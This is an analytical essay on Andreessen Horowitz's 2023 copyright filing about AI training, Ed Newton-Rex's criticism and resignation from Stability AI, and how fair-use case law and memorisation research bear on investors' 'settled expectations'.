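# Ed Newton-Rex's criticism of Andreessen Horowitz's copyright filing

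## The 2023 copyright inquiry and Ed Newton-Rex's part in it

In autumn 2023 the US Copyright Office asked the public whether AI companies should need permission, or have to pay, to train models on copyrighted work. Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and is often called a16z, responded on 30 October with an 11-page filing. The firm argued that copyright liability would cripple AI development and upset expectations on which investors had already spent billions of dollars. About two weeks later Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and AI executive, resigned from Stability AI over the comments the startup had sent to the same inquiry.

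Newton-Rex does not mention a16z in his resignation letter, which is about Stability's comments. His criticism also applies to the a16z filing because both companies took the same position on the central legal point, that a developer may train a model on copyrighted work without asking the owner.

### Why training involves copying

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or sound after learning patterns from existing examples, called its training data. Developers collect the works, often by downloading them from the web, and store them as a dataset. A training program then feeds the works to the model in small batches. A text model has to predict the next word, while an image model is commonly given a picture with random noise added and has to estimate the noise. After each batch, the program measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions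 or billions of numbers that determine its output. Eventually the weights hold patterns from the whole collection.

The finished model can run without the dataset, but assembling the dataset required copying the works, and in US law the right to make copies belongs to the copyright owner. Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm summary, reports that in the Copyright Office's view, deleting the dataset afterwards does not change that. Models also sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and the Office considers that their weights can then contain copies of those works, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues*.

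The law firm Troutman Pepper (2023) wrote that Stability copied, or had someone copy, five billion images from the internet to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Andreessen Horowitz did not deny that copying takes place. Its *Comments of a16z* (2023) refers to "any copying necessary to extract statistical facts". The disagreement is over whether the law excuses the copying.

### Fair use

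The excuse on offer is fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission or payment. Judges decide it case by case, and Congress has told them to consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work;
- the nature of the copied work, since copying a factual work is easier to excuse than copying a novel or a song;
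- how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was;
- the market effect, meaning what the copying does to the market for the work or to its value.

Courts have no fixed formula for adding these up, and a judge could in principle excuse one AI developer and not another. In autumn 2023 there was also very little case law on generative models. On 30 October, the day a16z filed, Judge William Orrick became the first federal judge to rule on an early challenge to claims of this kind, in a suit by artists against Stability and others, according to Ball, Lalla and colleagues in *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*. His ruling decided which claims could go ahead but did not settle whether training is fair use.

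### What the Copyright Office asked

The U.S. Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers copyrights and advises Congress, but it does not decide infringement cases. In spring 2023, it held four public listening sessions on generative AI, with nearly 90 participants. On 30 August 2023, it published a notice of inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, which covered training, copyright in AI-generated material, liability for infringing outputs, and the imitation of artists' voices, likenesses and styles.

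On training, the Office first asked which copyrighted works developers use, where they get them, whether they keep them afterwards, and whether a model can "unlearn" a particular work. It then asked when unauthorised training would count as fair use. An important sub-question was whether a court assessing the market effect should look at whether a model's outputs compete with one particular copied work, with everything by the same author, or with the whole class of works. A songwriter might find it very hard to show that an AI system reduced one song's sales, but easier to show that cheap generated music is crowding the market for songs in general.

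The Office also asked about consent and payment. Should owners have to opt in before anyone trains on their work, or is it enough to let them opt out? And if developers need licences, how would they get them? The notice sets out several routes:

- A direct licence, which a developer negotiates with a particular rights holder.
- A collective licence, under which a management organisation negotiates for many owners and distributes the money among them.
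- An extended collective licence, which also covers owners in the same sector who never joined the organisation.
- A statutory licence, under which the law itself permits the use and the user pays a set royalty, whether or not the owner agrees.

The U.S. Copyright Office first set the deadline for comments at 18 October, then moved it to 30 October, with replies due by 6 December. It received more than 10,000 comments, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Study*. Fair use was the most contentious issue in them, according to Jenner & Block.

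The AI companies mostly made similar arguments. OpenAI told the Office that training qualifies as fair use and is consistent with established precedent. Google wrote that no permission is needed where the new use is transformative and "does not substitute for the copyrighted work". Complete Music Update's *Tech companies insist training AI models with existing content is fair use* (2023) quotes both, along with a similar passage from Stability. Anthropic argued that the law had recognised this sort of transformative use before and should continue to do so.

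Some support came from outside the industry. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free copyright licences, also told the Office that training is generally fair use (*CC Responds to the United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry*). It relied partly on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier in 2023 about a Warhol portrait based on another artist's photograph. Creative Commons took the decision to mean that courts should compare the specific purposes of the two uses, and it thought that training a model has a very different purpose from the original works, whose purpose is aesthetic. The Copyright Alliance (2023), which represents copyright owners, drew nearly the opposite lesson. In its reply to the AI companies, it argued that a transformative purpose no longer settles whether a use is fair, so older rulings are a weaker guide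 than Anthropic supposed.

### Newton-Rex and Stable Audio

Newton-Rex had built generative AI himself before making this argument. He studied music at Cambridge. In 2010, he began writing a program that composes music, which he turned into a company, Jukedeck, whose website let people generate music for their videos. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought Jukedeck in 2019. He then worked as a product director in TikTok's AI lab and as chief product officer of Voisey, a music app that Snap acquired in 2020. He joined Stability in November 2022 and became its vice-president of audio in February 2023, according to the technology news site Silicon Republic.

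At that point he was, if anything, promoting the technology. In an interview that spring he predicted that AI would make music more valuable to its owners, because software could lengthen a track for an advert or change its instruments to suit a scene. Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches text-to-music generator trained on licensed content* referred to those remarks in September 2023, when Stability released the product his team had built.

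That product was Stable Audio, which generates music and sound effects from a written description. Stability had trained Stable Diffusion on images scraped from the web without their creators' consent. For Stable Audio, it used more than 800,000 files from AudioSparx, a stock music library, and agreed to share revenue in return. Newton-Rex told the technology site TNW that he had wanted to show what a developer could do with licensed data, and he described the model as the state of the art in music generation "for a couple of months" (*He quit a GenAI leader in protest*, 2023). *Time* magazine named Stable Audio one of the best inventions of 2023. It is unclear how much money reached musicians, because Stability AI promised "economic and creative value for all parties" in *Announcing Stable Audio, a product for music & sound generation* but gave no rate.

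Stability made its deal with the AudioSparx library, whose artists could then opt out of the training. About 10% did, according to DailyAI's *Stable Audio produces hi-fidelity AI-generated music*. Artists who missed or ignored the offer were included. They had much more say than the artists whose images were used to train Stable Diffusion, but Stability did not ask each musician for permission.

A licensed dataset can evidently still include music by people who do not want to be in it. Jerry Anders, who records as Anders Manga, sued Stability and AudioSparx's side of the deal in December 2025. He alleged that he had ended his dealings with the library and opted out that year, but that the companies kept using his music, according to *Musician Anders Manga (Jerry Anders) files pro se copyright complaint* (2025) on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits. He also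 complained that his agreement with AudioSparx predated generative AI. The blog reports that he lost because the judge read the licence against him, and that the judge later refused to alter the judgment.

The arrangement has outlasted Newton-Rex's time at the company. Stability trained Stable Audio 3.0, released in May 2026, on 806,284 AudioSparx files plus recordings under Creative Commons licences, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks*.

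### The resignation

Stability's comments to the Copyright Office ran to 23 pages. On the first page, the company called AI development an "acceptable, transformative, and socially-beneficial use of existing content" and said that fair use protects it. Newton-Rex singled out this sentence when he announced his resignation on X on 15 November 2023. Music Business Worldwide then published his full statement, *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI*, in which he says that he had been unable to change the prevailing opinion at the company.

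Newton-Rex gave a legal reason for disagreeing, that models can compete with the works they learn from, and a moral reason that he kept separate from the question of fair use. He wrote that Stability's position was "fairly standard" among large AI companies and in many ways more nuanced than that of some of its competitors. He thanked its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, for the chance to build Stable Audio. He also wrote "I'm a supporter of generative AI", as long as it did not exploit creators by training on their work without permission.

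Stability did not change its position. Smith (2023) reports in *Stability AI's outgoing head of audio reckons GenAI is broken*, an interview for the European startup news site Sifted, that the company thanked Newton-Rex for his contribution and wished him well, and that Mostaque replied to the post on X by sharing the company's submission. Newton-Rex told Smith that he did not think the AI companies were acting out of malice. He wanted future legislation to require, at a minimum, the creator's consent, and he was open to payment as a share of revenue, money up front, or equity in the company. He later founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models whose developers license their training data.

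### His tie to Andreessen Horowitz

In the same article, Smith lists "scout investor for Andreessen Horowitz" among Newton-Rex's occupations. Silicon Republic had also called him a scout for the firm, the day after he resigned.

A scout is someone outside a venture capital firm who finds young companies and makes small investments in them on the firm's behalf. Sifted found that the European scouts for Sequoia, a rival firm, were mostly entrepreneurs and people with experience running companies. Less is public about a16z, which has no official page on a scout programme. According to Superscout, outside reports that a16z has not confirmed describe investments of $10,000 to $25,000 each, with the scout keeping part of the profit.

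Both articles describe the role in the present tense, so Newton-Rex was apparently still a scout in the weeks after a16z sent its filing. Neither gives a start or end date, and it is unclear how long he kept the role. Finding startups is a different job from writing a firm's legal comments, and there is no sign that he had any part in the filing or inside knowledge of it. If he held a share in the profits of AI startups, he probably stood to gain from cheap training data, the opposite of what he argued for, but neither article mentions any investment he made. The safest reading is that he had a working connection with the firm and publicly rejected a legal position that it shared with his employer.

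The a16z filing had been in the press for about a week when he resigned:

- 30 August 2023: the Copyright Office publishes its notice of inquiry.
- 30 October: the comment period closes, and a16z submits its filing.
- 2 November: Complete Music Update reports that the submissions are public and quotes Stability's.
- 7 November: the blog News Controller (2023) carries a press report on a16z's warning that AI investments could lose much of their value.
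- 9 November: The Deep Dive, a Canadian business site, runs the headline "A16z Wants to Ignore AI Copyright Issues".
- 15 November: Newton-Rex announces his resignation from Stability.

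## What Andreessen Horowitz told the Copyright Office

Andreessen Horowitz's 11-page filing opens with more than four pages on the promise of AI before turning to copyright. The firm described software that checks medical scans for signs of cancer, tutors pupils at a school in Palo Alto and advises baseball managers, and it said AI was at least equal to electricity and microchips. The legal argument and the case against licensing follow, at about three pages each.

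The firm was open about its interest as an investor in AI startups. It has also invested in music companies, and Music Business Worldwide's *Andreessen Horowitz's thoughts on AI* lists stakes in the distributor UnitedMasters, the voice-cloning platform Kits.ai and Royal, a blockchain-based platform for investing in music. But the firm disagreed with most of the music business about AI training. Universal Music Group and the National Music Publishers Association told the same inquiry that copying on this scale goes far beyond fair use.

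### The argument, premise by premise

1. Generative models need an enormous amount of material. Large language models train on something close to everything ever written, and since copyright is so easy to obtain, much of that material will be under copyright.
2. Training does not exploit anything that copyright protects. Copyright covers an author's expression, such as the particular words of a novel, but not facts or ideas. A training program extracts facts and statistical patterns from a great many works, and its purpose is not to store any of them.
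3. The outputs rarely resemble particular works. In the overwhelming majority of cases they are not "substantially similar", in the copyright sense, to anything in the training data. Even researchers who attack the models to get training text out of them recover very little, roughly 1%.
4. Courts have already allowed copying of this kind. Search engines, book search and video game emulators all required developers to copy whole works, and judges excused it because the developers were after information in the works and put it to a new use.
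5. Investors relied on this understanding of the law. Over a decade or more they put billions of dollars into AI in the belief that developers may do any copying needed to extract statistical facts. These settled expectations helped to make the US the world leader, and upsetting them would put future investment at risk.
6. Copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of models. A company worth many billions might be able to pay for licences, but startups could not, so the largest technology companies would face less competition. China would also gain on the US.
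7. Licensing cannot solve the problem. Developers cannot negotiate direct licences for blog posts, social media threads and customer reviews, and deals with large rights owners would cover only a small part of what a model needs. A collective or statutory licence would fail because nobody can identify the owners of many of the billions of works involved. If each owner received more than a negligible sum, developers would owe tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

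Andreessen Horowitz compared AI licensing to the US music licensing system that the Copyright Office oversees under the Music Modernization Act. That system has had trouble matching royalties to owners, even with only about 25 million musical works. The firm expected the same trouble to be many orders of magnitude worse for AI, with most of the money reaching no one.

Some of these claims are about existing law. If the firm is right about what training extracts, how rarely outputs resemble the originals and what the earlier cases decided, training is fair use and developers owe nothing, however cheap or easy licensing might be. The Supreme Court has treated fair use as one of the limits that keep copyright compatible with free speech, so the firm also argued that Congress should be wary of making developers pay for a use that is fair.

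The claims about startups, China and unpayable royalties describe what would happen if the law required permission for training. They would give Congress a reason to exempt AI developers even if the courts decided that training is not fair use, but they do much less to show that it is fair use now.

The firm mentions settled expectations twice. They first appear as the last of four background facts, before the legal argument. After discussing the court cases, the firm cites them again, in a sentence that starts "Among other things", as one reason why liability would be misguided. The firm claims that investors read the law correctly and that changing it now would do damage. It does not argue in either place that the money investors spent makes the copying lawful. The Deep Dive began its report with the possible loss in value of AI investments, which fairly describes one of the firm's worries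 but is a poor summary of the filing.

### The three court decisions

All three cases come from federal appeals courts, and the copier won each time on the point the firm cares about:

- *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003): a search engine copied a photographer's pictures from the web to make thumbnails. The court allowed the thumbnails because they helped people find images and were too small and coarse to replace the originals.
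- *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015): Google scanned millions of library books from cover to cover. The court allowed it because the scans let people search for information about books, and the short snippets on display were no substitute for reading them.
- *Sony v. Connectix* (2000): Connectix copied the PlayStation's built-in software while working out how to make the console's games run on a computer. The court allowed it because Connectix had to copy the code to study functions that copyright does not protect, and its finished product contained none of Sony's code.

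These are good precedents for letting a company copy a whole work to make something else. In each case, however, the public saw little or none of the original expression in the final product. The comparison with AI therefore depends heavily on the firm's claim about outputs, because a model that can reproduce a whole novel looks much less like Google's index.

### What the 1% figure measures

The firm took its figure from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave models the start of a passage from the models' training data, and counted the passage as memorised only if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Tokens are short chunks of text, and 50 of them make about 25 words. Models trained on text with duplicates removed reproduced 1.2% of passages, compared with 3.6% for models trained without that step.

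The 1% is a share of training passages, but the firm cited the paper when discussing the share of a model's answers that copy something. Answers in ordinary use could well contain much less copying, because most users do not type in the opening of a training document and ask for the rest. Carlini and colleagues similarly argued that memorised text that is hard to find is also less likely to come out by accident.

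But 1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text. The same paper estimates that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. That would be about 8 gigabytes, as much text as thousands of novels, though much of it is probably boilerplate repeated across the web. The test also doesn't count copies with a word or two changed, which could still infringe copyright.

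The firm quoted a real result, but it chose one from the low end of the researchers' findings and drew a more comforting conclusion than they did. The researchers found that memorisation was more common than people had believed, and they expected it to get worse as models grew unless developers took steps against it. Within a family of models, the larger ones memorised two to five times as much as the smaller ones. Longer prompts also brought out more memorised text. In a test set that deliberately over-represented repeated text, the largest model completed 33% of passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt.

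Later work suggests that an average is the wrong measure. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tests models that anyone can download on more than 150 books, from *Ulysses* to a handbook on model railways. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, describes an extreme case in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given a short snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter book, generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The model also produced hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered large parts of some books from commercial models as well, but 10% or less in most experiments.

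Memorisation is evidently very uneven, so one book may be almost entirely recoverable while most others are not. An author who sues will care about their own book rather than the average across the dataset. In a case the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court has already held that memorised text can infringe copyright both in a model's outputs and inside the model itself. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote.

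The firm's position still has serious defenders, including the copyright scholar Matthew Sag. He thinks that cherry-picked examples of memorisation prove much less than people suppose, and that coaxing parts of an article out of ChatGPT under abnormal conditions does not make the training unfair. But he does not think a developer could justify training as transformative if its model produced infringing text in very large volumes in ordinary operation. None of these extraction experiments shows that happening, but they do make it harder to defend the firm's 2023 claim that the idea of a model storing protected works is "a plain misunderstanding of the technology".

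### What the firm has argued since

Andreessen Horowitz raised copyright again in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) summarised the firm's submission in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* and urged the government to clarify that existing copyright law protects developers' ability to train models. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* quotes sharper passages from the submission, in which the firm accused "legacy media companies" of "waging war" over training data. The firm wanted the Justice Department to intervene in pending lawsuits and tell judges that training is fair use. It argued that training is transformative, takes no more data than it needs and poses no risk to the market for the originals. It also repeated its warning about China. Neither the summary nor the passages PYMNTS quotes mention investors'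 expectations.

They are also missing from *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (Perault, 2026), the firm's fullest later statement on the subject. Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, focuses on readers rather than investors, and argues that anyone who can lawfully access information should be free to read, analyse and build on it, with or without a machine. The main example is search engines, which copied the web without negotiating with each site, while site owners used a small file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone.

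Perault would bar developers from bypassing paywalls and let copyright owners act against infringing outputs. Publishers could also use new technical standards to state their preferences about AI. But these standards would be voluntary, and a website's terms of service could not forbid training that copyright law allows. Musicians could ask developers not to train on their work, but they would not get the right to refuse that Newton-Rex has asked lawmakers for.

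Perault is more favourable to licensing in the essay than the firm was in its 2023 filing, where it called the willingness of large copyright owners to make deals "irrelevant". He welcomes a market in which developers pay for private data or for the right to show protected material in their outputs. But he still holds that nobody should need a licence to train on publicly available material.

Perault discussed the same ideas with Derek Slater in *AI's Data Access Question*, an episode of the firm's policy podcast. Slater is a copyright specialist who used to work at Google and has consulted for Andreessen Horowitz. He called memorisation one of several "corner cases", and pointed out that Google Books also holds complete copies of books and uses filters to limit what people see. He went further than the essay did on pirated books, saying he saw no easy distinction between a book in a file-sharing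 download and an ordinary web page. According to the episode's disclosure, his views are his own.

Slater also described public data as "startup capital". He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could compete with Google because they could train on the open web, and that a licensing requirement would deny the next startups the same chance. This argument is the closest to the filing's earlier appeal to expectations, but it concerns companies that don't exist yet, while the filing was about money that investors had already spent.

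The firm's other recent policy work adds little on this point. In *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, another podcast episode from 2026, Perault endorsed the White House's view that most AI training is fair use. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* lists nine priorities for Congress, none of them copyright. In a filing on federal science policy, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), the firm asked the government to release its own data and the results of research it funds under licences that allow AI training. That would give startups training data without infringing anyone's copyright.

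The firm therefore no longer appeals to settled expectations in its public case, although it has not withdrawn the argument. Perault makes a similar argument on behalf of the public, writing that people should not lose their "existing freedom to learn" because they use AI. Both arguments object to taking away something that someone already has.

On 1 September 2026, as the firm had asked, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, arguing that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use. The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces the statement. It is unclear whether the firm's request influenced the department. The department repeated the firm's arguments about startups and foreign rivals, but it took no position on whether licensing would be financially or logistically feasible, which the firm had called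 all but impossible. Sag's summary of the statement does not list investors' expectations among its arguments. He agrees with most of the statement and notes that the judge is free to ignore it.

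## Whether investors' expectations justify limiting creators' rights

Newton-Rex has no known public reply to the a16z filing, so his case against it has to come from his general comments about AI companies. He came closest to addressing the firm on 4 February 2026, when he tagged a16z in a reply to an X thread about $500 million in funding for ElevenLabs, an AI voice company. He asked how much of the money would go to "the creatives whose work ElevenLabs trains its models on". A few hours later he guessed that the lack of an answer wasn't a good sign, according to LunarCrush, a site that keeps copies of X posts.

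In a post on 31 October 2025, Newton-Rex wrote that he felt "pretty sorry for Udio users", who had thought they were buying into something that would last. Universal Music had just settled its lawsuit against Udio, an AI music generator, and Udio had switched off downloads. But he put the blame "100% on Udio", because it could have licensed its data from the start. He would presumably tell investors that their complaint is also with the company that took the legal risk, not with the musicians who sued. Investors have less claim to sympathy than subscribers, since they take risks for a living.

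### The premises behind the argument

The firm's appeal to settled expectations takes up only a few sentences. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. Investors believed that existing law allowed the copying.
2. The belief was reasonable.
3. They invested because of it.
4. Upsetting the belief would do harm.
5. That harm outweighs the claims of the people whose work developers copied.

Andreessen Horowitz asserted the first, third and fourth premises and cited court decisions that support the second. In its view, training affects none of the "legitimate rightsholder interests" that copyright protects, so it apparently saw nothing to weigh and left out the fifth. That view is correct only if the firm is right about fair use. Anyone who doubts its position on fair use will want an argument for the fifth premise, which is the hardest to defend.

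### What investors could reasonably believe in 2023

Investors had reasonable grounds for the belief. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, traces the use of large datasets full of copyrighted works to university researchers, who found over decades that bigger and more varied datasets made better models. The practice was established by the time investors arrived, and they could point to the search engine, book search and emulator cases. But a university lab has a stronger case under the first fair use factor than a company selling the result, and none of those cases involved a program that writes books or songs.

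No US court had decided whether AI training was fair use when a16z sent its filing. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, Judge Stephanos Bibas was the first to decide, in February 2025. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had sued Ross Intelligence, a startup that trained a legal search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points in court opinions. In 2023 Bibas thought the facts were too disputed to decide most of the case without a trial, but in 2025 he changed his mind and ruled against Ross. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026), he also called the issues "hard under existing precedent". If a federal judge could change his mind about the same case, investors could reasonably hope to win, but they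 could hardly call the law settled.

Investors had also been warned. Artists sued Stability in January 2023, and music publishers sued Anthropic on 18 October. On 23 October, a week before the filing, Axios' *The big risk behind the AI investment boom* (2023) suggested that venture capitalists might be making their "biggest binary bet ever", since successful lawsuits could wreck the finances of companies that had raised billions. AAP (2023), the American publishers' trade association, attacked the phrase "settled expectations" in its reply comments that December. The New Republic's *Silicon Valley's Big A.I. Dreams Are Headed for a Copyright Crash* likewise argued that the industry was wrong to think the legal issues were settled.

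Axios added that venture capitalists didn't seem to care about the lawsuits. This weakens the third premise, because investors who would have invested anyway did not rely on any view of the law. The firm cited no evidence of what investors had believed, although it footnoted many of its other claims. Some investors probably did rely on the precedents. Those who invested around 2015 have a better claim to innocent reliance than those who invested in autumn 2023, when the lawsuits were public.

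Even a sincere belief might not cover everything developers did. Newton-Rex has repeatedly pointed to court records about pirate libraries, which he says supplied books to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and in February 2026 he wrote that "The AI industry was built on piracy." The Google Books decision gave investors reason to expect that a company could legally scan books lent by libraries, but much less reason to expect that it could legally download books from a pirate site.

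### The cost of getting it wrong

The firm's fourth premise is stronger. In US law a company can infringe copyright without knowing it, and the owner of a registered work can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A developer that trained on a million registered works could owe between $750 million and $30 billion even if the court accepted that it had acted in good faith. In January 2026, Newton-Rex himself shared music publishers' estimate that damages in their new suit against Anthropic could exceed $3 billion.

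Companies would also get no notice before a court ruling applied to them. Congress can delay when a new law takes effect, but a judge who rejects fair use is deciding what the law was all along. It does seem harsh to ruin a company for conduct that competent lawyers thought was lawful at the time.

The Copyright Act already deals with people who wrongly believe their copying is fair use. A reasonable belief helps to keep damages out of the wilful range. It also removes statutory damages if the copier works for a non-profit school, a library or an archive, or is a public broadcaster. Congress did not give commercial companies this protection. Even a librarian's honest mistake only reduces what the library owes. The copying is still unlawful, and the library has no right to continue it.

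What happened to Ross partly supports each side. It closed its research platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Bibas ruled on fair use more than three years later, so legal uncertainty can close a startup before anyone knows who is right. That is a good reason to want a clear rule soon, but a clear rule requiring permission would also end the uncertainty.

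Investors can also adapt. *Andreessen Horowitz leads $80 million bet on startup seeking to tame AI* (Roberts, 2024) reports that in August 2024 a16z led an $80 million investment in Story, a startup that wants to use copyright to constrain AI. The investment suggests that the firm saw a way to make money even if copyright constrains AI, though one deal is weak evidence and the firm may have been hedging.

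### Creators relied on the law too

Newton-Rex wrote in his resignation letter that society has set up the economics of the arts so that "creators rely on copyright", and that he could not see how training on their work without permission was acceptable in such a society. A songwriter who spent ten years building a catalogue also made an investment, expecting that other people would need permission to copy the songs.

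If investors' reliance counts, creators' reliance must count too, and the creators' claim looks stronger because they relied on a right that Congress had written into the statute. Investors were predicting that judges would extend an exception to that right.

The firm's second reference to expectations uses the phrase "investment-backed expectations", which is familiar from US property law. The Supreme Court used it in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) as one test of whether a regulation had taken so much from an owner that the government had to pay compensation. The regulation had stopped a railway company from building over its station. The test protects people's plans for their own property, but the firm applied the phrase to plans for using other people's property.

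Creators' reliance has limits, though. Nobody who wrote a novel in 2005 was counting on income from AI licences, and copyright has never guaranteed authors freedom from competition. The firm could reasonably say that training alone did not deprive most of them of anything they had planned on. Newton-Rex needs his market-effect argument to answer this.

Other critics of the filing spent less time weighing investors' expectations against creators' rights. Gizmodo accused the firm of defending "wealthy investors over the unwashed masses of the creative class". *With AI, Big Tech is No Longer Pretending to Care*, a post on the copyright blog Illusion of More, described millions of creators laughing at the firm's hubris. But a rich investor can have a fair complaint about a retroactive penalty, so wealth isn't really the issue. The same blog's *"Fair Use" is Not a Great Business Plan* makes the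 better argument that investors who "made a bad bet" on fair use should live with it, and that neither they nor creators should ask Congress to rewrite the doctrine.

### Golan v. Holder and the Napster investor

In 1994, to meet treaty obligations, Congress gave copyright protection to many foreign works that had been in the US public domain. Conductors, musicians and publishers who had been using these works for free challenged the law in court. Their claim to have relied on existing law was much stronger than the AI investors' claim, because the works had been free to use and nobody had needed to guess how a judge would rule.

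The Supreme Court still upheld the law, by six votes to two, in *Golan v. Holder* (2012). The majority reasoned that anyone may use a public domain work, but that using it does not give them a permanent right to keep doing so.

Congress had limited the burden on existing users, however. Nobody owed anything for past use. People who were already using a work could continue until a year after the owner gave notice. Anyone who had made a new work from an old one, such as a translation, could keep exploiting it if they paid reasonable compensation.

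*Golan* concerns what the Constitution allows, so it doesn't settle what Congress should do about AI. But the terms Congress chose are a sensible guide to how much protection honest reliance deserves. Applied to AI, they would support limits on damages for past training and some time to arrange licences, but not free copying afterwards.

The Napster litigation went much worse for the investor. Hummer Winblad, a San Francisco venture capital firm, invested in the music-sharing service in May 2000, about five months after the record companies sued Napster. One of the firm's partners became Napster's chief executive. Napster lost in court and went bankrupt. Universal and EMI sued Hummer Winblad in 2003, arguing that it had helped run an infringing business, and in 2004 the judge refused to dismiss the case.

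That falls well short of finding the firm liable, and the claim depended on an unusual degree of control that an ordinary investor with a small stake doesn't have. Still, the case shows that a venture capital firm's optimism about copyright gives it no special protection, and that funding a company already facing a lawsuit can increase the firm's legal risk. It also partly supports a16z's worry. If investors could be held liable for a company's infringement as well as lose their stake, some will probably avoid lawful startups too.

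### Competition with the training data

Newton-Rex argues that Congress told judges to consider the market effect, and that generative models can produce work that competes with what they were trained on, so he doesn't see how the training can be fair use. This argument is incomplete as a reading of the statute, because market effect is one of four factors. Judges have usually asked whether the copy replaces the original, while an AI song mostly competes with songs in general.

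To count that kind of competition, a court has to accept market dilution, the theory that a model harms authors by filling the market with rival works even if it copies none of them in its output. Newton-Rex has collected evidence for it on X:

- In November 2025 he cited figures from the streaming service Deezer, where 34% of newly uploaded songs were AI-generated.
- The same month he pointed to AI music appearing in the charts every week.
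- In February 2026 he shared a British report in which 58% of photographers had lost work to AI and 86% of authors said it had reduced their earnings.

The evidence fairly consistently indicates that AI competes with human creators, although upload counts do not measure listening and survey respondents cannot always tell why their income fell. Newton-Rex also argued in January 2026 that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person, are by definition trying to compete with their training data.

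It is harder to show that unlicensed copying causes the harm, because a model trained only on licensed music, like the one Newton-Rex built, would also compete with musicians. He has a partial answer in a post from 31 January 2026, where he described the AI business model as copying creators' work and then selling the product cheaply, which the company can do because it didn't pay for the copies. If developers needed permission, their products might cost more, some creators would refuse, and the rest would share in the revenue. The size of the effect would depend on the price of a licence.

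Opponents reject the theory altogether. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the tech industry group Chamber of Progress told a California court in August 2026 that copyright exists to prevent infringement, not creative competition (EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026)). They also warned that claims of speculative harm to competition could block useful general-purpose tools. Sag likewise argues that the law should not count dilution as a harm. If a human novelist reads a thousand thrillers and then writes a better one, the older authors have no claim, however many sales they lose. Newton-Rex replies to such comparisons that a person who learns from a book does not make a copy that copyright law covers, whereas an AI company does. He is right about the copying, but that does not settle whether sales lost to a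 non-infringing rival should count against the AI company.

### Whether investors read the law correctly

On 9 May 2025, the Copyright Office released what Jenner & Block describe as a "pre-publication version" of its report on AI training. The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It considered training for research and analysis more likely to qualify, but thought that commercial use of vast numbers of works to make competing expressive content went beyond established fair use, especially if the developer had obtained the works illegally. It accepted the theory of market dilution while acknowledging that it was untested.

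That is much closer to Newton-Rex's position than to the firm's, though the report does not bind judges. The Office had not published a final version by September 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, and its head, Shira Perlmutter, was in court fighting the government's attempt to remove her.

In June 2025, two California judges ruled on whether training AI on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training was highly transformative and fair. He rejected the argument that AI output would dilute the market for the authors' books, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. He held separately that Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, and Anthropic later settled.

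In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm. He thought dilution would often defeat fair use, since AI could "flood the market with competing works" (quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump's administration just sided with OpenAI in a key fair use case*). Newton-Rex took encouragement from this in November 2025, writing that Chhabria had strongly disagreed with the Anthropic ruling. He did not mention there that Meta had won. Sag points out that Chhabria's remarks on dilution were not needed for the result and that the parties had not briefed the issue, so other judges can disregard them.

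EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each decision depended on the evidence in that case. Neither decision gave developers the general permission that a16z said investors had been counting on.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Philadelphia, then issued two decisions that support different conclusions. In April 2026, at an early stage of the case, it sided with UpCodes, finding the company's use of copyrighted technical standards transformative. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, thought the decision might help AI developers but would not be easy to apply to them.

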